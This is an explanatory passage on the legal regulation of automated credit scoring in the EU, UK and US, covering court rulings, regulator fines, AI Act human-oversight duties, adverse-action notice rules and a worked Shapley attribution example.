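The CJEU suggested that, in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible for a company to tell someone how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it can work even if nobody can summarise the model as a whole. The CJEU did not make this kind of explanation compulsory.

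A counterfactual can help someone contest a decision if it concerns a fact they can check. If our applicant already uses only a third of her available credit, she would be surprised to hear that doing so would have earned her 40 more points. She might then discover that the agency has no record of her credit limit. A statement that she would have passed with a longer credit history would be equally true but would lead her away from the error. The ruling does not specify who chooses among true counterfactuals, and a company has little reason to choose one that exposes its mistakes.

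It is also unclear whether the "result" that has to change is the score or the lending decision. An agency can say what would have raised the score, but only someone who also knows the cutoff can say what would have led to approval. If the agency owes the explanation, as it does after the SCHUFA ruling, the applicant may learn how to gain 15 points but not that she needed 40 to be approved.

Applicants should use the more basic right to see their own data as well as the right to an explanation, because an accurate explanation may still rest on a wrong entry. The CJEU pointed out that checking whether the data are accurate falls under the opening words of Article 15(1), not under the provision on the logic of the decision.

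On the two conflicting profiles, the court said that CK could use her right of access to obtain the one the operator had relied on, if the agency had withheld it. The agency would also have to explain why that profile differed from the score it had sent her. This partly addresses the expert's concern about false explanations, but CK would still depend on the agency to tell the truth the second time, unless an authority or a court examined the evidence.

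### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA both invoked trade secrecy. They have a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying their models, and customers could use some details to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Austrian expert wanted, also deserve protection.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian statute excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

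This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for accountability, because a forum can examine the model even if it is kept secret from the applicant. But somebody has to start the proceedings, and the authority needs staff who can assess what it receives. Few people would pursue a case over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK, who won a final judgment in 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

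### The Hamburg fine

Regulators can act without waiting for an individual to sue. In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against an unnamed financial company. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing and did not give them sufficient information when they asked for reasons.

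The authority treated the company's cooperation and considerable efforts to improve its process as strong reasons to reduce the fine. The company accepted the fine. Thomas Fuchs, the authority's head, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons for them in an understandable way.

The authority fined the company for failing to explain the refusals and did not announce any finding that it was wrong to automate them. The authority did not say in its account whether any of the customers later received a card. Such a fine gives other lenders a reason to prepare better explanations, but it may do little for the people whose complaints prompted it.

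The Berlin data protection authority took this approach before Hamburg did. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* describes a €300,000 fine against a bank that had failed to explain the automated refusal of a credit card. In both cases the lender itself made the automated decision, so neither authority needed the SCHUFA ruling's broader theory that a score can be an automated decision.

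### KSV1870 and other Austrian decisions

An Austrian case tested that theory. A man applied to the electricity supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the supplier's system generated a welcome message at 13:29 and a refusal for insufficient creditworthiness at 13:30. The man found another supplier and looked into the refusal. heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent* reports that he found that KSV1870 had miscalculated his score, which the agency later improved.

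The privacy organisation noyb, which represented him before the Austrian data protection authority, describes the case in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025). The authority found that KSV1870's fully automated rating, which had prevented the contract, violated Article 22. It forbade the agency to use his data for such ratings in future unless he consents. It also reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency and required them to explain their decisions.

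The decision shows how responsibility can be divided after the SCHUFA ruling. The agency was responsible for the unlawful score, and the supplier was responsible for failing to give the customer information about its own automatic refusal. The supplier refused the customer one minute after welcoming them, too soon for a human to have plausibly reviewed the case, so the authority did not have to decide how much independent judgment would have been enough.

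The ban is narrower than some of the publicity suggests because it protects only one complainant. The decision was also not yet final in September 2025, when noyb expected the companies to appeal. noyb says the CJEU clarified that fully automated ratings "in this form" are inadmissible. That is a fair description of ratings for which no exception applies, but the CJEU left room for exceptions based on national law, consent and contractual necessity.

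Other Austrian bodies had already begun to apply the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Within two weeks of the judgment, the data protection authority (DSB) sent the financial services trade association a circular, *Mitteilung der Datenschutzbehörde* (2025), alerting its members to the special right to information about credit scoring. In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court partly upheld a complaint filed in December 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court found an agency's information about its purposes and decision-making logic inadequate.

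A duty to explain a score does not guarantee that the score is based on good evidence. *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (heise online, 2026) reports that Austria's Supreme Court has allowed credit scoring without any real information about a person's payment behaviour, objecting only to trade in addresses. An agency could therefore clearly and truthfully explain a score that contains very little information about the individual.

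### The German Federal Court of Justice in October 2026

The main German follow-up to the SCHUFA ruling was four separate cases against the agency. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of every score about him that it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. The table listed a rating level, the probability that he would meet his obligations, and risk assessments for categories such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history. The probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

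This man had received plenty of data but had no way to connect the figures with his own circumstances, or even with each other. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his claim for an explanation, and the higher court in Dresden granted it in part.

In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) examined how German courts were applying the European rulings. In her title, she accuses them of following a "principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the EU principle that national courts must make European rights effective in practice.

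On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside the Dresden judgments and sent all four cases back for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. A claimant is entitled to the fuller explanation only if a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score. Pfitzer explains that the court made this easier to prove, because it can be enough that a refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. The court also required explanations to be understandable.

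Observers disagreed about who had won. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, presented the outcome as a victory for the data collectors, while Pfitzer emphasised the lower burden of proof. Both have a point because the claimants lost the orders they had obtained in Dresden but gained a rule that could help many others. An applicant knows when the bank refused her and can find out when it requested her score, but she normally cannot know what happened inside the bank in between.

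The rule on timing is a sensible response to that imbalance, but it does not settle what counts as independent judgment. An analyst who spent an afternoon studying the file before the score arrived may refuse the loan as soon after receiving the score as an automated system would.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated merely because SCHUFA is replacing its old model. The title, which means "transparency only when it hurts", describes a real weakness. If the right to a full explanation depends on a decision that relied on the score, a person may be unable to find out what is wrong with her record until she has been refused. Someone who wants to correct an error before applying for a mortgage has only the ordinary right to see her data.

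SCHUFA has announced a replacement score that should be easier to explain. It adds up points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, so that consumers can follow the calculation themselves. The new score resembles the old points-based scorecard and would make many of the counterfactuals that the CJEU had in mind simple to state. Consumers would still not be able to tell from it what a lender's cutoff was or whether an employee had considered anything besides the score.

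A German government bill of 2024 would have replaced Paragraph 31 with a provision covering how scores are calculated as well as how they are used, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would make automatic refusals easier to justify, although applicants would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

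### The British test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

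The Act also changes the rules for decisions that count as solely automated. The EU prohibits such decisions when they have significant effects, unless an exception applies. The British rules, in force since February 2026, generally permit them and apply the stricter regime only to those that use sensitive data, such as health data. A lender that refuses a loan automatically must still give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

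British law thus focuses on what the employee did, whereas the SCHUFA ruling focuses on how much the score influenced the decision. The two approaches will often give the same result, but could differ if an employee carefully considers the whole file and refuses credit because of the score. The employee's involvement looks meaningful, but the lender may still have drawn strongly on the score. The British reference to profiling makes the score's influence relevant too, but does not specify how much weight to give it. British courts may take the CJEU's recent rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

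The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, explained the idea in more detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote under the earlier law. Under the guidance, reviewers should actively check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, and weigh it together with the other available information. They also need the authority and competence to go against it. The German adviser who sees a red light and cannot change it would not meet this standard, even if he speaks to the applicant for an hour, but the risk analyst probably would.

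California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making use a similar test. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These requirements closely match two of the four conditions of effective oversight, power to change the outcome and access to the relevant facts, but not the other two, self-control and fitting intentions.

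## The EU rules on human oversight of credit scoring

The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but it contains few rules on how to design a scoring system or prepare the staff who oversee it. Two newer EU laws fill part of this gap. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the companies that make and use AI systems. Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 gives borrowers a right to have a person re-examine their case. Member states had to apply the Directive's rules from 20 November 2026, while the Act's main oversight duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027.

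### Why credit scoring counts as high-risk

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The Act's preamble explains that these systems determine access to money and to essentials like housing, electricity and telephone service, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

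The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this category. According to the law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, the draft covers scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages, whether the lender runs them itself or a third party provides them, but not systems used only for pricing. This distinction is somewhat awkward, because a high enough interest rate can amount to a refusal.

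A lender cannot avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, but never those that profile people. In *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers*, a study of cooperative banks, Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ (2026) conclude that AI credit scoring always involves profiling and is therefore always high-risk, however closely people oversee it.

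A lender might have more success arguing that its model is not AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The Commission's guidelines on this definition, which are also non-binding, appear to exclude logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that is still the most common technique for automated lending decisions. But BaFin, the German financial supervisor, counts it as machine learning. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ advise lenders to assume that the Act applies until a court decides.

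That advice is prudent, but if the Commission's reading prevails, the lender in the earlier example may have no duties under the Act for its table of points. The fixed rules that German bank managers described to Züger and colleagues would probably fall outside the Act too, and it would then do nothing to make them clearer to staff.

### Provider and deployer

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. When a central cooperative bank develops software for local banks, the central bank is the provider and each local bank is a deployer.

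A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or starts using another system for a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on a legal blog, points out that a company can therefore become a provider without having developed anything. A bank that used a general-purpose chatbot to judge applicants' creditworthiness would take on a provider's duties.

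The provider and deployer roles are harder to assign when a credit agency does the scoring. An agency that develops an AI scoring model is its provider. Because it also runs the model and sells only the score, it is arguably the deployer too, and a bank that only receives the score may be neither. The table assumes the simpler case of a lender that buys a system and runs it itself.

| Duty | Who has it | What that party needs from the other |
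|---|---|---|
| Article 13: usable output and instructions | Provider | Knowledge of how the lender will use the score |
| Article 14: design that people can oversee | Provider | A lender that carries out the measures left to it |
| Article 26: staff, monitoring and records | Deployer | Instructions that suit its own applicants and procedures |
| Article 86: explanation to the applicant | Deployer | Enough information about the model to explain its part |

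### What the provider must supply

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. The accompanying instructions must cover what the system can do, how accurate it is, which foreseeable misuses could cause harm and how people should oversee it. They do not have to include the formula, so a vendor could still keep that secret. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ note that applicants have no right to see the instructions.

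For the applicant who scored 580, good instructions would include a warning to the reviewer that a missing credit limit can lower the points for use of credit. But the provider can write that warning only if it has foreseen the gap in the data, and the lender is more likely than the provider to come across that gap.

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the remaining duties under *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that flags missing entries, or identify measures for the lender to carry out, such as asking for a bank statement. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

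- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it safely to a halt.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to review each decision. It does normally require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. A lender that automatically refuses everyone with a credit score below 560 could therefore comply if someone monitors the system and can detect a fault and stop it, although GDPR Article 22 may still prohibit the refusals.

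The duty concerning automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that authorities will find it hard to enforce a requirement of awareness. They have a point, because a provider can put a warning on the reviewer's screen but does not control how many files are in the queue, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still be subject to it.

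### What the lender must do

Article 26 requires the lender to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is being used on them. If the lender has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

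Because an overseer must have authority, a German adviser who cannot change a red light would not qualify, however well the bank trained him. The bank would have to assign the task to somebody else or give him more authority.

The Act's provisions on data help the applicant less. To the extent that the lender controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A credit limit is relevant, but this standard concerns the general suitability of the data and does not clearly require anyone to notice that one customer's limit is missing.

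Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, criticise how the Act divides the work of oversight between provider and lender. The provider chooses the oversight measures, though it may not know the setting in which staff will use them. The Act treats the lender, which does know the setting, mainly as the party that carries out those measures. Providers must collect information about a system once it is on the market, but the Act does not require the provider and lender to work out the oversight measures together before the lender starts using the system. Corrêa and colleagues fear that too much of the burden will then fall on the individual overseer, whom they call "the last and weakest link".

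A large bank can insist on such cooperation in its contract with the provider. A small bank that takes a standard product has less bargaining power, and the local cooperative banks described earlier had no influence on their partner's software.

The Act also originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, not to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still sets the stricter requirement that overseers be competent, but it covers fewer people. An adviser who only passes on the result may never receive training in how the system works.

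### The applicant's right to an explanation

Under Article 86, an applicant can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the applicant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

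This right applies even if the decision is not solely automated, unlike the special right to information in the GDPR. If an analyst reads the file of the applicant with 580 points and refuses her partly because of the score, the applicant can ask what part the score played. The lender should also be able to tell her things that a credit agency could not, such as the lender's cutoff and the analyst's reasons. The lender would still need the provider's help to explain how the model arrived at 580.

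*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is more doubtful and predicts that the right will remain secondary to the GDPR. One reason is that Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The Consumer Credit Directive now provides a very similar right for ordinary consumer loans, so Article 86 may matter most for mortgages and other lending outside the Directive.

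### The postponement to December 2027

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, because technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready.

Many systems will be exempt even then, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives lenders a reason to introduce new models by November 2027 and then change them little. But lenders retrain their models on new data, so how many systems remain exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

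It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus did not postpone its chapter, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date that the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) had given consumers. But the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act, and every scoring system in use today predates December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 yet. The argument looks fairly strong on the wording, although it would leave the right with almost no effect for more than a year.

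EU standards and guidance also do not yet set out the details of good oversight, such as how many files a reviewer can reasonably handle in a day. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. In May 2026, Data Protection Report counted three standards available in draft, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, with most of the others still in preparation. The Commission's draft guidelines from that month cover which systems are high-risk, but it had yet to issue guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission has also drafted guidance on reporting serious incidents.

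### Overlap with banking law

Banks already have to govern their models under financial law. For example, under the EU's capital rules, banks that use statistical models to calculate their capital needs must complement those models with human judgement and oversight. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates banking supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. *AI regulation in financial services*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, cautions that this does not mean the two sets of rules fit together seamlessly.

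To avoid duplication, the Act lets banks include much of the required documentation in their existing records, and it treats a bank that complies with the financial rules on internal governance as fulfilling the Article 26 duty to monitor the system. The bank must still assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it.

This saves work, but the two bodies of law have different aims. Capital rules protect depositors and the financial system from bad loans, while the AI Act is meant to protect applicants' fundamental rights. Even careful monitoring of defaults does not reveal mistaken refusals. The two laws do not contradict each other, so a bank can obey both at once, but this does not mean that existing bank supervision already protects applicants.

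### The Consumer Credit Directive

Under Article 18 of the Directive, a consumer can request human intervention when a lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. This entitles her to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It also entitles her to express her point of view and to ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her about her right to human intervention.

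The word "involves" makes the right much broader than the one in GDPR Article 22. The applicant does not have to show either that no human took a real part in the decision or that the lender drew strongly on the score. The right also covers systems that are not AI, such as points-based scorecards and the fixed rules of German banks. For most people refused a consumer loan, the Directive is probably more useful than the AI Act.

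However, Article 18 does not specify who has to carry out the review. It does not require the reviewer to have the competence and authority that the AI Act demands of overseers, or to be someone other than the person who made the first decision. If an adviser just re-enters the same data, the light will be red again. The man with the severance payment would have benefited only if his request had reached someone who could make an exception. The Directive also generally excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000, so the parents on parental leave would have had to rely on other rules.

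A directive binds member states, which must turn it into national law, and an applicant generally cannot enforce it directly against a private bank. The deadline for adopting national rules was 20 November 2025. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ report that Germany had only a government draft three weeks before the deadline. If a country is late, its consumers may have to wait for the new right even after the EU's starting date.

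### Testing the rules against experience

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines common assumptions about oversight. The paper adopts the four conditions of effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues and illustrates how each can fail, but it does not interpret the law. Most of its examples come from medicine, policing, transport and welfare. They show that a problem can occur but not how often it occurs in lending.

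Formal authority to override a system may have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a system that sorted job seekers into three categories, and advisers were formally allowed to override it. But the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A lender that behaved like this would breach Article 26, but a supervisor would have to check more than the job description to find out.

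Transparency can also mislead the people it is supposed to help. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. When the system recommended the wrong treatment and added a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The EDPS still recommends explanations, and cites other research in which they reduced overreliance on automated systems when tasks were difficult. For credit scoring, where reviewers have no natural sense of the right score, the EDPS favours models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Corrêa and colleagues object that the AI Act addresses the benefits of explainability but not these side effects.

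Experienced people are also prone to automation bias. In a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, those at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion. The EDPS suggests training overseers with examples of the system's failures. Like Sterz and colleagues, it also suggests having them reach their own judgement before they see the system's output. The AI Act does not require lenders to withhold the output until then.

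A system will not necessarily refer the cases it cannot deal with to a person, although another common assumption is that it will. It may not detect that a case is unusual, and even if it detects uncertainty, it will refer the case only if it is designed to. The yellow light in German banks has this weakness. Reviewing a sample of automatic refusals would help to find the errors it misses, but the EDPS warns that sampling finds them late and does not directly help people outside the sample.

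The largest gap in the AI Act is that it does not address the overseer's intentions, meaning what they are trying to achieve. Articles 14 and 26 cover the overseer's power and access to the facts reasonably well, and touch on self-control by referring to automation bias and "support". In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the automated notices, but performance targets rewarded them for volume. A bank that pays its reviewers per file closed could create the same problem, even if they are competent, trained and authorised. The EDPS cites a Commission experiment in which recruiters and lenders tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

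### Design and organisation as a defence

Under the AI Act, providers must manage risks, check their data for bias and test for accuracy before a lender uses the system. Article 14 gives human oversight a particular role where risks persist despite these other requirements, so a provider cannot properly excuse a poor model by pointing to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Defenders of the Act can argue from this that the individual reviewer is only a small part of it, in reply to the common complaint that such laws treat an unreliable machine as safe once an unreliable person oversees it.

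The duties also fall on companies. If a reviewer lacks time or authority, the lender, not the reviewer, has broken Article 26. Corrêa and colleagues argue that because the lender is free to organise its own oversight, it has a duty to define the overseer's tasks and test them first. This is their interpretation, not the wording of the Act, but it is sensible. It also fits the EDPS's view that an organisation should respond to a missed error by asking why its procedures allowed it, instead of looking for a scapegoat.

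This defence is convincing about blame but weaker on compensation, because the Act does not settle who has to compensate an applicant for a wrong refusal, and the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in February 2025. Whether the duties improve decisions will depend largely on what supervisors inspect. They can hardly check whether a reviewer was "aware" of automation bias when making a decision, but they can ask how many files the reviewer received, what happened to colleagues who overrode the system, and whether anyone looked at a sample of the refusals.

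## The reasons American lenders must give for a refusal

An American lender that turns down an application must give its specific principal reasons, whether it relied on a scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer. In Europe, an applicant's right to an explanation depends largely on what part an automated system played in the decision.

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it. The Senate committee behind the requirement expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and that rejected applicants would learn where their credit standing fell short. The Federal Reserve originally wrote Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, took over writing the rules in July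 2011, according to CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

### What a refusal notice must contain

Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, a lender cannot explain a refusal merely by citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "You scored 580 and needed 620" would therefore be inadequate, even though the applicant would learn from it how far she was from approval, which she would not learn from the required reasons.

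Under the bureau's official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must either give the reasons or tell her she has a right to them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

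The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" in the notice without adding that the residence was too short. The CJEU requires much more, since a European applicant must be able to understand how a company used her data, although the American duty covers more refusals.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires a lender that relies on outside information, such as a credit agency's report, to disclose that it did so. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. An applicant's rights to information can therefore depend on how the lender obtained a record. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history.

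Disclosing the factors behind an agency's score does not satisfy the lender's separate duty to give reasons for its decision. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU worried that the agency would owe no explanation and the bank would be unable to give one. American law places the duty on the lender regardless of who calculated the score, so a lender that buys scores needs enough information to explain its refusals.

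### When a person took part in the decision

A lender must still give reasons when an employee reviews the application, but the review can change which factors it must cite. If the scorecard alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the scorecard. If the applicant passed the scorecard and an employee then refused her, the reasons must be factors the employee reviewed, whether or not the scorecard also used them.

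The commentary also covers cases in a "gray band", where the score leads to neither approval nor refusal. The applicant in the earlier example, with 580 points, is in this band. If the reviewer refuses her because she has just changed jobs, the notice must include reasons from both the scorecard and his review, such as "use of credit" and "length of employment". The lender therefore needs a record of what the reviewer considered, because an explanation of the score can't include it.

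American lenders cannot avoid the duty to give reasons by involving an employee who contributes little to the decision, whereas GDPR Article 22 gives lenders a reason to do so. But the duty does not give applicants a right to have someone reconsider the refusal, so an applicant who receives an accurate notice may still have nobody to appeal to.

Accurate reasons can be harder to get from a reviewer than from a scorecard. A developer can change one input and rerun the scorecard to see the effect, but nobody can do this reliably with a person's judgement. A finance researcher told Züger and colleagues that one German bank refuses applications on gut feeling. A reviewer who does this might look through the file afterwards for a respectable reason. That reason could justify a refusal and still be inaccurate, because it was not why the reviewer refused.

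### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendments

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars, a form of guidance for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. Circular 2022-03 stated that the duty is the same for machine learning as for conventional methods. ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that the bureau rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

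The sample forms in Regulation B contain a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI could not rely on this checklist when none of its reasons accurately or specifically described the real one. A lender that used unusual data would then have to write its own reason.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Applicants can no longer cite them as the bureau's current position. But the statute and regulation they interpreted are still in force, and neither has an exception for models that a lender cannot understand. The requirement that reasons describe the factors "actually considered or scored" is in the commentary, which the bureau did not withdraw. States can also take action over automated lending, as Massachusetts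 did against the student lender Earnest in 2025.

The bureau then amended Regulation B itself. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a final rule of 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The bureau now says that ECOA does not provide for this kind of liability. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

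The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, which is critical of it. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* describes a separate amendment that narrowed the collection of data on small-business lending from 30 June. Neither amendment removed the duty to give reasons.

The April rule may not survive in its present form. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October 2026. The NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs, and Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

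### Two rankings of the same points

Even with a simple scorecard, a lender has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. Suppose the lender in the example stops referring applications and refuses everyone who scores below 620. The applicant has 20 points for her use of credit and 30 for the length of her credit history. Her 80 points for payment record are above average, so her payment record is not a reason for the refusal.

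The lender could compare her with applicants who barely passed, or with everyone who applied. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of credit | 20 | 55 | 35 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 25 |

The main reason for her refusal is her use of credit if the lender compares her with applicants who barely passed, but her credit history if it compares her with all applicants. The official commentary expressly accepts both methods, along with any other that produces substantially similar results to either.

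Both rankings are correct. The first seems to explain a refusal better, because it compares her with people who had just enough points for approval. The second shows where she differs most from the average applicant, who may have scored well above or below the cutoff.

The choice of comparison matters to her because she is more likely to notice that a credit limit is missing from her record if the notice lists use of credit first. The lender can easily list both factors when only two are weak, but if there were thirty factors and the notice had room for four, the choice could decide whether she hears about the mistaken one. The commentary does not require the lender to tell her which comparison it used.

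### Shapley shares when inputs interact

Subtracting points from an average works because a scorecard simply adds them up. In many newer models, the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose such a model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 15%. The model gives these estimates:

| Applicant's problems | Estimated default risk |
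|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% |
| High credit use only | 14% |
| Short credit history only | 12% |
| Both problems | 24% |

The applicant has high credit use and a short credit history, so the lender refuses her. High credit use alone adds 4 percentage points to the risk and a short history alone adds 2, but together they add 14. The other 8 points come from the combination, and an attribution has to divide them between the two factors.

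The Shapley method, which comes from the theory of how to divide the gains of cooperation, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. For an input i, the share is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is a set of inputs that does not include i. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the model's estimate when only the inputs in S are present, so the last bracket gives the change from adding i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

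With two inputs there are only two orders, each with a weight of one half. If high credit use comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 14%. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 12% to 24%. The calculation for credit history works the same way:

Credit use: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (24 − 12) = 8 points

Credit history: ½ × (12 − 10) + ½ × (24 − 14) = 6 points

The shares add up to 14 points, the full difference between her risk and the 10% baseline. Each input's share is its separate effect plus half of the 8 points from the combination.

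Our applicant could get approved by fixing either problem alone. Lowering her credit use would reduce her risk from 24% to 12%, and a longer credit history would reduce it to 14%, because removing one problem also removes the whole effect of the combination. These figures are correct, but she might misread them and conclude that she had to fix both problems. Subtracting the 8 points for credit use from 24% gives 16%, and subtracting the 6 points for credit history gives 18%, both of which are too high for approval.

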